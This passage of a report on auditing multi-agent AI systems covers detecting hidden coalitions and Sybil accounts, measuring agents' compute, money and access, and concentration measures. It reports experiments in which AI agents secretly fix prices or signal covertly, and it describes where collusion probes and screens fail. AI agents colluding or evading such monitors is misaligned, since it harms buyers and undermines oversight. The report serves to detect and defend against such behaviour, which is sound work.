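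Firms can also add up figures without revealing them to one another. Suppose one agent uses 50, 70 and 90 GPU-hours a week at three cloud providers. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The net changes might be +13, −20 and +7, which sum to zero. The providers then report 63, 50 and 97. The body that collects the reports learns the true total, 210, but not how much any provider supplied.

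This could be useful for compute, since fairly few companies rent out much of the hardware. It would catch an agent that stays below each provider's limit by spreading its work among them. But the providers have to know they are reporting on the same agent, so the method depends on shared identifiers, which open environments lack. It also can't detect a provider that reports a false figure.

Some privacy schemes add random noise to published totals so that nobody can tell whether any one agent is in the data. They suit statistics about ordinary users but work poorly for finding one exceptional agent, because the noise has to be large enough to hide it. It might be better to keep identities hidden until a total passes an agreed limit, and then require a legal order to reveal the principal. Reid and colleagues report that it is unsettled what kind of institution would run such a system.

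Voluntary pooling will also miss the agents whose owners have the most to hide, because those owners can choose providers that don't take part. An agent that avoids one member's logs for this reason will probably avoid the others' too. Adding more volunteers would then make the logs agree with one another and shrink the estimate of missing agents, even though those agents stayed hidden.

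## Finding groups among agents that look separate

An auditor who has the records can start looking for two kinds of group. One party may run many accounts that look independent, or agents with different principals may coordinate. A shared payment card is good evidence that one party runs several accounts, but it won't expose two rival firms whose agents fix prices. It makes sense to begin with the strongest evidence, because it is also the easiest to check and the weaker kinds produce many false alarms.

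### Shared keys, payers and parents

If two accounts sign their requests with the same private key, they almost certainly have the same owner, unless somebody stole the key. A shared payer or parent agent is nearly as strong a sign of common ownership. The auditor lists every key, payer and parent in the logs, links any two agents that share one, and treats each chain of linked agents as a possible group. If agent 1 shares a key with agent 2, and agent 2 shares a payer with agent 3, all three go into one group. In the marketplace of eight agents, this method would group C, D and E, which share a payer.

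These chains can also group unrelated agents. A reseller may pay the cloud bills of a thousand separate customers, which would put all their agents in one group. A simple safeguard is to count how many agents share the item. A payer shared by three agents is evidence that they are connected, but one shared by three thousand is probably a reseller.

Other details can link accounts in the same way. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a 2026 study of a marketplace where software posts paid tasks for people, found one account that had used three names across 20 tasks. Counting customers by name would have given three instead of one. Some accounts also gave a callback address, where a website automatically sends results. Two accounts with the same private callback address probably send results to the same system.

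An auditor who finds nothing shared has learned much less, because new keys cost almost nothing.

### Dense links in the interaction graph

*Community detection* divides a graph into groups whose members are more strongly connected to one another than to outsiders. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) uses a standard version that works on any graph with weighted links. The marketplace of eight agents can illustrate its five steps.

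1. **Weight the links.** Suppose the weight is the GPU-hours of work that one agent passes to another. H passes 40 hours to B and 60 each to C, D and E. B passes 50 to F, and F passes 40 to G. A has no links, so it drops out.
2. **Score the possible splits.** Splitting the graph between H and B cuts links worth 40 hours, but so does splitting off G alone, which tells the auditor very little. The *normalised cut* penalises lopsided splits. It divides the weight of the cut links by the total link weight of each side, then adds the two results. (A link inside one side counts twice, once for each end.) Separating C, D, E and H from B, F and G scores 40/400 + 40/220 = 0.28, while separating G from everyone else scores 40/40 + 40/580 = 1.07. Lower is better, and no other split scores below 0.28.
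3. **Use a shortcut for large graphs.** Fifty agents can split into two groups in more than 500 trillion ways, so nobody can try them all. Instead, the auditor calculates one number for each agent from the whole table of links (technically, an eigenvector), so that strongly linked agents tend to get similar numbers. Agents with positive numbers go in one group and those with negative numbers in the other. In the example this gives the same split as step 2.
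4. **Check that the groups are real.** The method produces two groups even when the graph has none. So the auditor compares the average link between two agents in the same group, here 30 hours, with the average between agents in different groups, here 3.3. The ratio is 9. A ratio near 1 would mean that the split is meaningless.
5. **Repeat within each group.** The auditor stops when the ratio gets too low or when small changes in the data change the answer.

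The result groups H with C, D and E, although H pays its own bills. H may belong to their group, or it may just be a good customer. Ordinary trade also creates dense clusters, as when ten bakeries buy from the same local mill, so a cluster in the graph is only a reason to look more closely.

The links used to find groups also have to indicate a real relationship between agents. On Moltbook, Li drew a link whenever one agent commented on another's post, and found that only about 1% of links ran in both directions, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. About 86% of first contacts came from new posts in the feed. A graph of these comments would mostly reflect which posts the site showed each agent.

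### Matching timing and behaviour

Li infers, mostly from timing, that one operator ran the four accounts that wrote 32% of a set of Moltbook comments. In 877 cases, at least two of the four commented on the same post, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Of the comments with a usable date, 99.8% came on 5 February. A script that worked through a list of posts and commented from each account in turn would produce this pattern.

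Li argues that independent agents would not coordinate like this by chance, but separate bots could also arrive within seconds of one another because they watch the same feed. That seems less likely here, since the four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a new post and so weren't simply racing to be first. Comparing them with other fast bots on the same posts would give better evidence.

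Default settings can also make unrelated agents look coordinated. Agents built with OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wake on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more. Two that happen to wake at noon will keep being active at the same times for weeks.

Irregular timing doesn't rule out a common operator either. Similarly, *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that strictly regular posting can be enough to show that an account is automated, but that an automated agent may also post at odd times because another user mentioned it or its owner's laptop shut down.

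### Detecting Sybil identities

Methods for detecting Sybil identities look for accounts under common control, which the owner may have disclosed. The formal definition of Sybils in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) includes even two accounts that one owner runs openly. Each detection method relies on an assumption that may not hold for a real group.

| Method | What it assumes | When it goes wrong |
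|---|---|---|
| Match keys, payers and callback addresses | The owner reuses something traceable | The owner keeps everything separate, or a reseller pays for strangers |
| Look for clusters with few outside links | Fake agents deal mainly with one another | The fakes also do real business, or honest newcomers have few contacts |
| Match timing, text or choices | One script or set of instructions runs them all | The owner varies them, or strangers use the same model |
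| Verify each identity's owner | Legal identities are hard to obtain in bulk | The owner uses shell companies or other people's names |

Clusters of agents with few outside links matter most when agents gain status through activity. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulates a clique of five to ten agents that call one another constantly to appear popular. Of the ranking methods tested, the one based on usage gave the clique the most weight, while one based on both usage and how well agents did their work gave it substantially less.

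Verification is meant to make Sybils expensive to create, rather than to find them afterwards. Some systems use biometrics or social connections to prove that each user is a different person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that neither approach works for agents, which have no body and cost almost nothing to copy. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity, much as Tomašev and colleagues do. Creating a thousand owners that look unrelated would then be costly, but the operator would still have to add up each owner's agents.

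### Screens for price collusion

Competition authorities have long tried to find groups from behaviour alone. They use *screens*, which are statistical tests for prices or bids more typical of a cartel than of competitors.

One way to screen for cartels is to look for prices that hardly move. Competition Policy International's *Why Screening Is a "Must Have" Tool* (2019) attributes this screen to Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, who argued in 2006 that a cartel's prices are higher and respond less to costs. Suppose mills' costs range from £300 to £360 a tonne over a year. Competing mills' prices should roughly follow those costs, while a cartel that has agreed on £450 may charge that all year.

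A second screen compares pairs of sellers. The auditor predicts each seller's bids from costs and demand, subtracts the predictions from the actual bids, and checks whether the two sellers' remainders rise and fall together. In public procurement, authorities also check whether firms seem to take turns winning. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research in which machine-learning models trained on such patterns in one jurisdiction worked well in others. It also cites screens that remained informative when only some bidders colluded.

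The calculations are easy to apply to agents, since a log of agents' prices looks much like a log of firms' prices, but the results are harder to interpret. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simulated market with three to eight selling agents, all with the same wholesale costs and each seeking its own profit. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When it removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. A search of the agents' messages would have revealed the coordination only when they had the private channel.

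Sellers can also match prices without colluding. In textbook competition, sellers with identical costs charge the same price, but it is close to cost. An auditor therefore needs to know the sellers' costs as well as their prices. A test designed for human firms may still miss collusion among agents, because agents can change prices every minute and could follow costs closely while keeping a large margin.

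*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs a form of collusion that does not change price levels. A test that examines one agent's prices at a time cannot detect it, so an auditor has to compare agents with one another.

Markets where sellers all rent the same pricing agent with the same settings deserve more attention than others. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in how much they value future profits, since the impatient ones have more reason to undercut the rest. Agents with the same settings would not differ in this way, so collusion among them could be easier to sustain.

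The OECD (2013) cautions that screens are not sufficient proof of a cartel and cannot distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit collusion, in which firms follow one another. This is a particular problem with agents, which can collude without agreeing to. *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (Pachnou and Westrik, 2022) reports that authorities mostly use screens to open investigations or decide which to pursue first.

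### Agents that are alike because they share a model

Agents running on the same model tend to do the same things, which is the main source of false alarms. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on one model came online at once to write a computer game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where nobody had suggested a subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

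Two agents choosing the same name, such as "mvp-game-loop", is weak evidence that they are coordinating, although among people it would suggest copying. If 60% of agents choose that name on their own, two unconnected agents will both choose it 36% of the time. Even if coordinated agents always used the same name, a match would then raise the odds of coordination by less than a factor of three. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all run on its models.

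Different models are not fully independent either. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of people gave the same answer 14% of the time across 12 topics, and pairs of different models did so substantially more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more alike if they came from the same company or were larger. One likely reason for the similarity between models, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), is that developers train models on overlapping data.

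An auditor can test whether agents act alike only because they share a model by comparing them with unconnected agents on the same model. Suppose five sellers on one model post identical prices on 90 days out of 100. The auditor runs five copies of that model with the same instructions and information about costs and demand, but no contact with one another. If the copies match on 85 days, the model explains nearly all of the sellers' matches. If they match on only 20, the auditor has good reason to look for a connection between the sellers.

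An auditor who can't run the model can shuffle the existing records instead. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl then shifted each agent's record in time, which preserved the agent's own habits but broke any alignment with the others. If the original records show no more coordination than the shifted ones, the agents' separate habits are enough to explain the apparent coordination.

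The agents showed little coordinated alignment when given plain instructions. When Riedl gave each one a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, they took on complementary roles without exchanging messages. The auditor's copies therefore need the same instructions as the suspects, as well as the same model, and an operator may have to demand the instructions from the suspects' owners.

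Comparing the suspects with unconnected copies fails when agents can coordinate without a connection. Suppose each seller works out that any copy of itself would hold the price at £450. The auditor's copies will do the same, so the suspects will look normal even though buyers still pay £450. The public listings board is also a problem, because letting the copies see one another's prices on it connects them, but hiding those prices removes information that an honest seller would use.

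The auditor could instead show each copy a recording of the board in which one rival's price has changed but costs and demand have not. If the copy changes its price too, it is responding to the rival. Honest sellers also respond to rivals' prices, so the test can show a link between the agents but not collusion. A link may be enough for an operator concerned with what the agents can do together to assess them as a collective, but a competition authority would need more evidence.

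### Shared information in hidden states

A model produces long lists of internal numbers, called *hidden states* or activations, and uses them to calculate its output. Two agents that behave alike may have quite different hidden states, so comparing hidden states might help to tell a real group from agents that only behave alike.

Berg and colleagues record every agent's hidden states many times. For each pair of agents, they estimate the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's and is zero if the two are unrelated. They use these values as edge weights in a graph, then split the graph using the community-detection steps above.

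They first tested this on 12 small neural networks that learned by trial and error. The networks belonged to three groups of four, each containing two pairs, and earned rewards for choosing the same action as their partners. In four out of five runs, the first split separated one whole group from the other two. Further splits identified all six pairs in every run. When the researchers swapped two agents between groups during training, rewards dipped and then recovered, but the hidden states showed the new membership in all five runs.

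A control experiment tested agents that behave alike without coordinating. The researchers trained 12 networks separately, each to follow one of three fixed rules. Networks with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time despite having no contact. Methods that grouped agents by behaviour wrongly reported three coalitions. The method that used hidden states correctly reported none, because agents in the same candidate group were only 1.01 times as closely related as agents in different groups.

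That result depended on giving every network different inputs. When all of them received the same inputs, the false groups reappeared. This also weakens the main test, because members of a group saw the same target and their hidden states may have matched partly for that reason. The same problem could arise in a real marketplace, where agents see the same prices.

The second test used a single small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of several agents. The researchers gave the model sentences about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave and treated its hidden states at the four names as if they were agents. The method recovered the two teams described in the sentences in all five sets of prompts. But when the sentences put Alice and Bob on one team while describing Alice as working with Carol, the method grouped the names by team label. Berg and colleagues recommend the method for screening and do not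 claim that it detects collusion. It still needs to be tested on language-model agents that interact with one another.

Most auditors couldn't use this method, because companies that sell access to a model usually return only its output, not its hidden states. An auditor would need those states for every suspect, so if the suspects used three providers, all three would have to cooperate. The method is more practical for a company that runs all its own agents on open-weight models.

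A related approach trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise collusion in hidden states. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested probes on four open-weight models. In one task, agents secretly signalled to one another while playing blackjack. The best method for each model scored at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The probes transferred only partly to agents that began colluding without being instructed to.

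*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that two probes had mostly learned to detect the instruction to collude, which could explain such scores. The researchers added agents that were told to collude and refused. The published probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders, scoring 0.46. A second probe, trained with refusers included, scored 1.00 but fell to 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' context. A third, trained on agents that chose for themselves whether to collude, partly detected the decision itself, scoring 0.73 without the instruction. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts to collude.

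### How many flags are right

When coordinated groups are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged groups are false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 clusters of agents, of which 10 are coordinated. A test that catches 90% of coordinated clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 9 coordinated clusters and 100 uncoordinated ones.

| | Clusters | Flagged |
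|---|---|---|
| Truly coordinated | 10 | 9 |
| Not coordinated | 9,990 | about 100 |
| All | 10,000 | about 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 flags are right, or about 8%. With a test that catches 45%, the figure would be about 4%.

The test is still useful because one in 12 flagged clusters is coordinated, compared with one in 1,000 of all clusters. Competition Policy International compares screens to medical screening, which picks out patients at higher risk because testing everyone thoroughly would cost too much. An auditor should likewise treat a flag as a reason to request payment records or run a comparison, not as a reason to suspend anyone's agents.

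*The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) shows that using several screens can reduce false positives. If a second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 8 true groups and 1 false one will pass both tests, so nearly 90% of the remaining flags will be right. But if both tests react to similarities between agents that run on the same model, many false alarms will pass both. If half of them do, the auditor is left with 8 true groups and 50 false ones, and only 14% of the flags are right. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as timing and payment records, is therefore better than running two tests of behaviour.

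Groups may also try to avoid detection, and they can usually disguise their behaviour more easily than their money or hardware. An auditor should therefore be slow to conclude that agents are independent just because they behave differently.

The auditor should record the evidence for each member of a group, since some memberships will be more doubtful than others. In the marketplace of eight agents, C, D and E belong together because they share a payer, while H's only link to them is the tasks it hands out. The group uses 360 GPU-hours a week without H and 420 with it, and the auditor should report both figures until someone establishes whether H is a member or a customer.

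## Measuring compute, money and access

After grouping the agents, an auditor can work out how much compute, money and access each agent or group holds. These are measured in different units, and nobody has a sound way to convert, for example, a password into GPU-hours, so it is better to report them separately than to combine them into one score.

### A measurement sheet

An auditor can fill in this sheet for every agent, then for each group and each principal.

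| Holding | Unit | Source | When to update | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | GPU-hours a week, by type of chip | Cloud provider's bill | Daily | Treating all chips as equal |
| Tokens | New input, cached input and output per week | Model provider's bill | Daily | Counting reused text as new work |
| Peak instances | Most copies running at once | Logs of the software that runs the agent | Continuously | Missing short bursts |
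| Reserved compute | GPU-hours a week, and the end date | Cloud contract | When the contract changes | Leaving it out because nobody has used it |
| Balance | Pounds | Bank or payment firm | Daily | Including money the agent can't spend |
| Credit | Pounds still available | Lender | Weekly | Leaving it out because the agent hasn't borrowed yet |
| Spending limit | Pounds per purchase and per week | Payment firm, principal | When it changes | Mistaking a limit per purchase for a total |
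| Credentials | List of systems they open | Identity registry, login records | Daily | Counting keys instead of what they open |
| Permissions | List of actions allowed in each system | Access settings | When they change | Missing permissions that come with a role |
| Critical tools | List of tools with few substitutes | Tool providers | Monthly | Overlooking a substitute |
| Right to create sub-agents | Maximum number, and what they inherit | Platform rules, agent's settings | When it changes | Ignoring sub-agents of sub-agents |

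The auditor can add up compute and money across a group, but not access, because agents' access can overlap. For example, a password gives the group the same access whether one agent has it or three do.

Weekly totals of compute use hide bursts. An agent could use 168 GPU-hours by running one GPU all week or 168 GPUs for an hour, and in the second case it might finish before anyone noticed. Frequent snapshots catch more bursts but can still miss short runs. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) analyses records of agents in commercial use and finds that 88.3% of recurring tasks belong to groups that typically repeat at least every 30 minutes. An hourly snapshot would miss many of these runs, so logging every start and stop is safer.

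Spending limits are easy to misread. In an example from *How to Count AIs*, an assistant lets one of its instances authorise purchases of up to $100. If that limit applies to each purchase, the instance could spend $5,000 in fifty purchases. The auditor should record both the limit per purchase and the limit per week.

The number of credentials an agent holds is also a poor measure of its power. Under the scheme in the same paper, whoever has a corporation's "owner" key can spend all its assets and sign contracts for it, while other instances may only be able to view network settings. One owner key gives an agent more power than a thousand of these view-only permits. Permissions can matter as much as money, since an agent without the right licence may be unable to enter a market however much it can spend.

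Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and database tables it may use. An operator with such a system could read most permissions from its own register. The operator would still need to check whether each agent may create sub-agents, because an agent that may create ten, each of which may create ten more, could soon be running a group of 111, including itself.

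### What an agent owns, may use and could obtain

For most rows of the sheet, the auditor needs to know what the agent owns, what it may use and what it could obtain quickly. Agents generally can't own property, so here an agent "owns" what its principal has set aside for it alone.

Suppose agent A uses 240 GPU-hours a week, which its principal has prepaid, and cannot get more. Agent H uses 60 prepaid GPU-hours a week, but it may also draw on 300 that its principal has reserved for general use, and it has a payment card with which it could rent 1,000 more within an hour. A has four times as much compute of its own as H, but H may use 360 GPU-hours a week to A's 240, and could soon have 1,360.

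"Quickly" should mean before the operator could react. If the operator takes a day to notice a problem and freeze an account, the auditor should count whatever the agent could obtain in a day. These amounts can't be used to calculate shares, though, because ten agents might all be able to rent the same 1,000 spare GPU-hours.

The agent may also own money that it can't use. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before they take on high-stakes tasks and forfeit it if they act maliciously or negligently. The bond would still belong to the agent's side, but the agent couldn't spend it.

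The compute an AI developer owns can also differ from the compute it can use. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Google owns a great deal of compute that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, can't use, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for something else. Counting only owned compute would therefore underestimate what OpenAI and Anthropic can use and overestimate what Google DeepMind can use.

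### Why compute comes first

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* that resources are a hard constraint on any agent. They define an agent as something that behaves in ways that promote particular goals, and it needs resources to do so whether it is running a vending machine or looking for new drugs. It can do without some resources, but it stops running if it loses its compute. Controlling an agent's compute therefore gives leverage over it, even if it doesn't fear being shut down, as long as it recognises that it can't finish its task without resources.

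They propose algorithmic corporations and use this argument to predict how AIs would manage them. The argument is a weaker reason to rank agents by compute, because it implies that an agent with no compute can do nothing, but not that an agent with twice as much compute has twice the power.

Compute is also a practical place to start, because providers already meter it for billing and a GPU-hour is roughly comparable across marketplaces. Access is harder to compare because its value depends on what the holder wants. For example, a login to the flour mills' delivery schedule is valuable only to someone who wants flour.

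### Converting chips and tokens

Some chips do far more work in an hour than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts chips into *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. If B ran on TPUv7s and everyone else used H100s, B's 160 hours would count as 368, and B would replace A as the largest user. Epoch AI cautions that a chip's real usefulness depends on the work, so a narrow lead after conversion may not be real.

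Many agents buy tokens from a model provider instead of renting chips. The provider may process requests from many customers on the same hardware, so the auditor has to estimate each agent's compute from the tokens it uses.

Token totals can greatly exaggerate the work involved, because an agent typically sends the model its whole history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and adds 2,000 tokens each time. It sends 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last. That makes 420,000 in total, of which only 40,000 are new. The provider can cache its calculations for the other 380,000 and reuse them with little extra computation. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) finds that cached tokens dominate, but that the proportion varies dramatically between applications. An auditor therefore can't correct every total by the same percentage and needs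 the provider's separate counts of new and cached tokens.

If one provider reports all tokens and another reports only output, their customers' totals aren't comparable, because agents can take in far more tokens than they produce. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a typical agent workload in which the median request contains 50,000–100,000 input tokens and produces 200–500 output tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding agents use far more tokens than a model in a conversation about code, largely because of the extra input.

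Each token also takes more computation on a larger model. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses 200 billion weights would do about 20 times as much computation per token as one that uses 10 billion.

### Where compute misleads

Measuring compute can understate the power of an agent that runs on an efficient model. Suppose two rival bakeries use AI agents to buy flour, and one uses a smaller model that needs about a twentieth of the compute. If the smaller model is good enough at buying flour, both bakeries can get the same deals, but a ranking by compute would put the more efficient bakery far below its rival.

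Billing records attribute stolen compute to the account's owner. If an agent steals a mill's access key, the provider will bill the mill, and the mill's use will seem to grow. When an account's use suddenly rises, the auditor should ask the owner whether they recognise the work before treating them as a large holder of compute.

An agent can also use other agents' compute legitimately by giving them tasks. H itself uses only 60 GPU-hours, the least of the eight agents, but B, C, D and E use another 220 on tasks from H. The total of 280 is more than A uses. The auditor should report the 220 separately because it is already in the other agents' totals.

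A cloud company might own every chip that the marketplace uses without running any agents there. Its compute is relevant to investigating who controls the agents, but not to ranking them.

### Availability, quality and quantity

An auditor may also want to compare the people and firms behind the agents. Sharp and colleagues do this by *availability* (whether someone has an agent at all), *quality* and *quantity*. Turning a model into a working agent takes software and expertise that many people lack, so access to a model doesn't guarantee availability. Quality covers how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which tools it can use, and its disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in negotiations and badly in customer service.

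Suppose two bakeries each use 100 GPU-hours a week. One runs a single agent on a large model, while the other runs 50 agents on a small one. They use the same amount of compute, but the first might be better at negotiating a complicated contract, and the second could ask every mill for a quote at once.

The sheet measures quantity fairly well by recording peak instances and the right to create sub-agents. It also records the tools that contribute to quality, but reasoning and reliability have to be tested. Availability is easy to miss because a bakery with no agent doesn't appear in any log, so an auditor has to start from a list of bakeries to find out which have been left out.

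### Measuring concentration

To see how concentrated compute is, the auditor calculates each holder's *share*, its percentage of total GPU-hours. The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. It approaches zero when compute is spread across many small holders and reaches 10,000 when one holder has everything. Squaring gives large holders more weight, so one holder with 20% adds 400 points, while two with 10% each add a total of 200.

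If the auditor counts the marketplace's eight agents separately, the index is:

24² + 16² + 12² + 12² + 12² + 10² + 8² + 6² = 1,464

Joining C, D and E, which share a payer, replaces three shares of 12% with one of 36%:

36² + 24² + 16² + 10² + 8² + 6² = 2,328

Another simple measure is the smallest number of holders that together have over half the compute. With eight separate agents, the number is three, because A, B and any one of C, D or E together have 52%. Once C, D and E are joined, they and A have 60%, so the number falls to two.

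| | Eight agents | C, D and E joined | H joined to them as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 24% | 36% | 42% |
| HHI | 1,464 | 2,328 | 2,760 |
| Number of equal holders with the same HHI | 6.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Fewest holders with over half | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The uncertainty about whether H belongs to the group therefore makes a difference of 432 points, half the 864 from joining C, D and E.

None of these figures shows whether the largest holder's share is surprising. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) applies the HHI to agents' market shares over a period of time and also compares the top agent's share with a target, which can be an equal share or one that reflects merit. Among eight agents, an equal share is 12.5%, so A has nearly twice that.

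Researchers also use the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one of many holders has everything. It is very sensitive to holders that have nothing. With C, D and E joined, the marketplace has six holders and a Gini of 0.34. If the auditor adds 94 registered accounts that never run, the Gini rises to 0.96, while the HHI remains 2,328. The Gini is therefore useful for studying availability, where people without agents should count, but poorly suited to finding powerful holders in a register full of idle accounts.

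The two measures can give different impressions of real data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates both for a network of 740 organisations involved in AI compute and hardware. The Gini is 0.881, which looks extreme, but the HHI is equivalent to only 540 on the scale used here, or about 18 equal holders. The paper describes the network as highly concentrated, which is true in the sense that the top 10% account for 85.5% of the total, but that 10% is 74 organisations and none of them dominates.

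### The comparison with US merger rules

US competition authorities use the HHI to assess mergers. Their 2023 Merger Guidelines class a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either takes it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The FTC, one of the two authorities, has confirmed that the guidelines remain in effect. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, also treats them as current.

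Joining C, D and E would meet both conditions, but the comparison with a merger is only an analogy. A merger changes a market, whereas C, D and E already shared a payer before the auditor noticed. The guidelines deal with firms that compete for the same customers, while the eight agents may be using their GPU-hours for unrelated work. The 1,800 threshold reflects concerns about weaker competition and higher prices, not how much compute a group would need to resist correction or break into another company's systems. An operator could reasonably treat a result above 1,800 as a reason to look more closely, but not as evidence of danger.

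### Denominators and growth

A share can be large simply because the marketplace is small. Six chips running non-stop would provide about 1,000 GPU-hours a week, so A's 24% is roughly one and a half chips. The share matters if A might crowd out other agents in the marketplace. The absolute amount, along with any compute A uses outside the marketplace, matters more for damage elsewhere.

The choice of denominator can also decide whether a holder crosses a threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 28% of the total for the five developers it covers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents are operating worldwide and about 20 million have been sold. OpenAI's share would then be about 11% of operating chips or 9% of chips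 sold, so a rule that applied above 10% would cover OpenAI only if the regulator counted operating chips. Even the 11% is uncertain, because the 90% interval for OpenAI's compute is 1.25 million to 2.19 million, or about 8% to 14% of operating chips.

Missing records can have a similar effect. If the marketplace actually uses 1,250 GPU-hours and the 250 missing from the records belong to many tiny agents, the HHI with C, D and E counted together falls to about 1,490. If all 250 belong to the payer for C, D and E, it rises to about 3,040.

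Growth rates can reveal a future leader while its share is still modest. If A's compute grows by 2% a week and G's by 20%, G will overtake A in the seventh week despite starting at a third of A's size. The auditor should compare each agent's growth with that of the whole marketplace, since G's share won't change if everyone grows by 20%. Very small agents cause false alarms because even an increase from one GPU-hour to three triples their compute. Setting a minimum size and averaging growth over several weeks would remove most of these.

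Measured growth also depends on the unit. Epoch AI reports that the electrical power of OpenAI's computing fleet rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a little over ninefold. It estimates that the fleet grew 17-fold over the same period when measured in H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an auditor who tracked only power would have underestimated the growth in computing capacity.

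### What the evidence from 2026 covers

There appear to be no published figures on how compute is divided among individual agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) analyzes data on about two quadrillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. By the summer of 2026, agents accounted for most of its tokens. But SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage* reports that OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's use of AI models, and its customers may not be typical. Agents' share of the computation is probably lower than their share of the tokens because they resend so much text.

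*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* gives some idea of how unevenly use might be spread among agents. Most of the workflows it analyses are small, but a minority of sessions, those that send several requests in parallel, account for most requests. This doesn't show whether the busy sessions came from a handful of principals or from a different one each time.

*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) measures how concentrated activity was among all 22 agents on AITRAP, a platform that one of the paper's authors created. The top four agents had 97.2% of the total activity score on 19 October and 49.4% six days later. The score depends on the platform's reward rules, which changed twice in between, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the other agents did more work. After a public disclosure suggested that some of the 22 belonged to the same entity, Lei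 and Lei also calculated the later figures with those agents counted as one. This raised the top-four share from 49.4% to 56.7% and the Gini coefficient from 0.577 to 0.625. These figures measure activity, and an agent's share of the compute could be quite different.

The evidence on firms is much better. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. One cloud company's chips may run the agents of thousands of unrelated customers, so these figures don't show whether a few agents hold most of the compute.

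## Measuring influence over other agents

An auditor can start measuring influence with the social-network methods that Tomašev and colleagues recommend. A sociological theory from the 1960s helps explain what those methods should measure.

### Power and dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) proposes that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if B badly wants something A can provide, and less if B can get it elsewhere. Emerson objects to ranking people by how powerful they are because A may dominate B but give way to C, so calling A powerful means little without saying over whom.

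Buyers on the flour website depend on the small agent that ranks the mills if they want good flour and have no other guide to quality. If four rival rankings appeared and buyers could switch in a minute, the agent would lose most of its power, even if just as many buyers still read its list.

Emerson gives no formula for combining the two factors, because he thinks it has to come from observation. As a rough measure, an auditor could estimate what an agent would lose if another refused to deal with it for a week. In the marketplace of eight agents, C spends 60 GPU-hours a week on tasks from H. It would lose about nine of those GPU-hours if it could find other work within a day, and all 60 if that took a month.

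H also depends on other agents. It directly assigns 220 hours of work a week, 180 of them (82%) to C, D and E. The payer those three share could withdraw them all at once. If H couldn't find anyone else to do the work, the payer might have more power over H than H has over the three agents. Emerson describes coalitions of this kind as one way for weaker parties to restore the balance of power, since acting together denies the stronger party its alternatives.

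In this theory, power is a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. A log in which C accepts every task from H is therefore weak evidence that H has power over C, because C may want the work. A record of how C responded when H asked it to drop another customer's job would be more informative.

### Three measures of centrality

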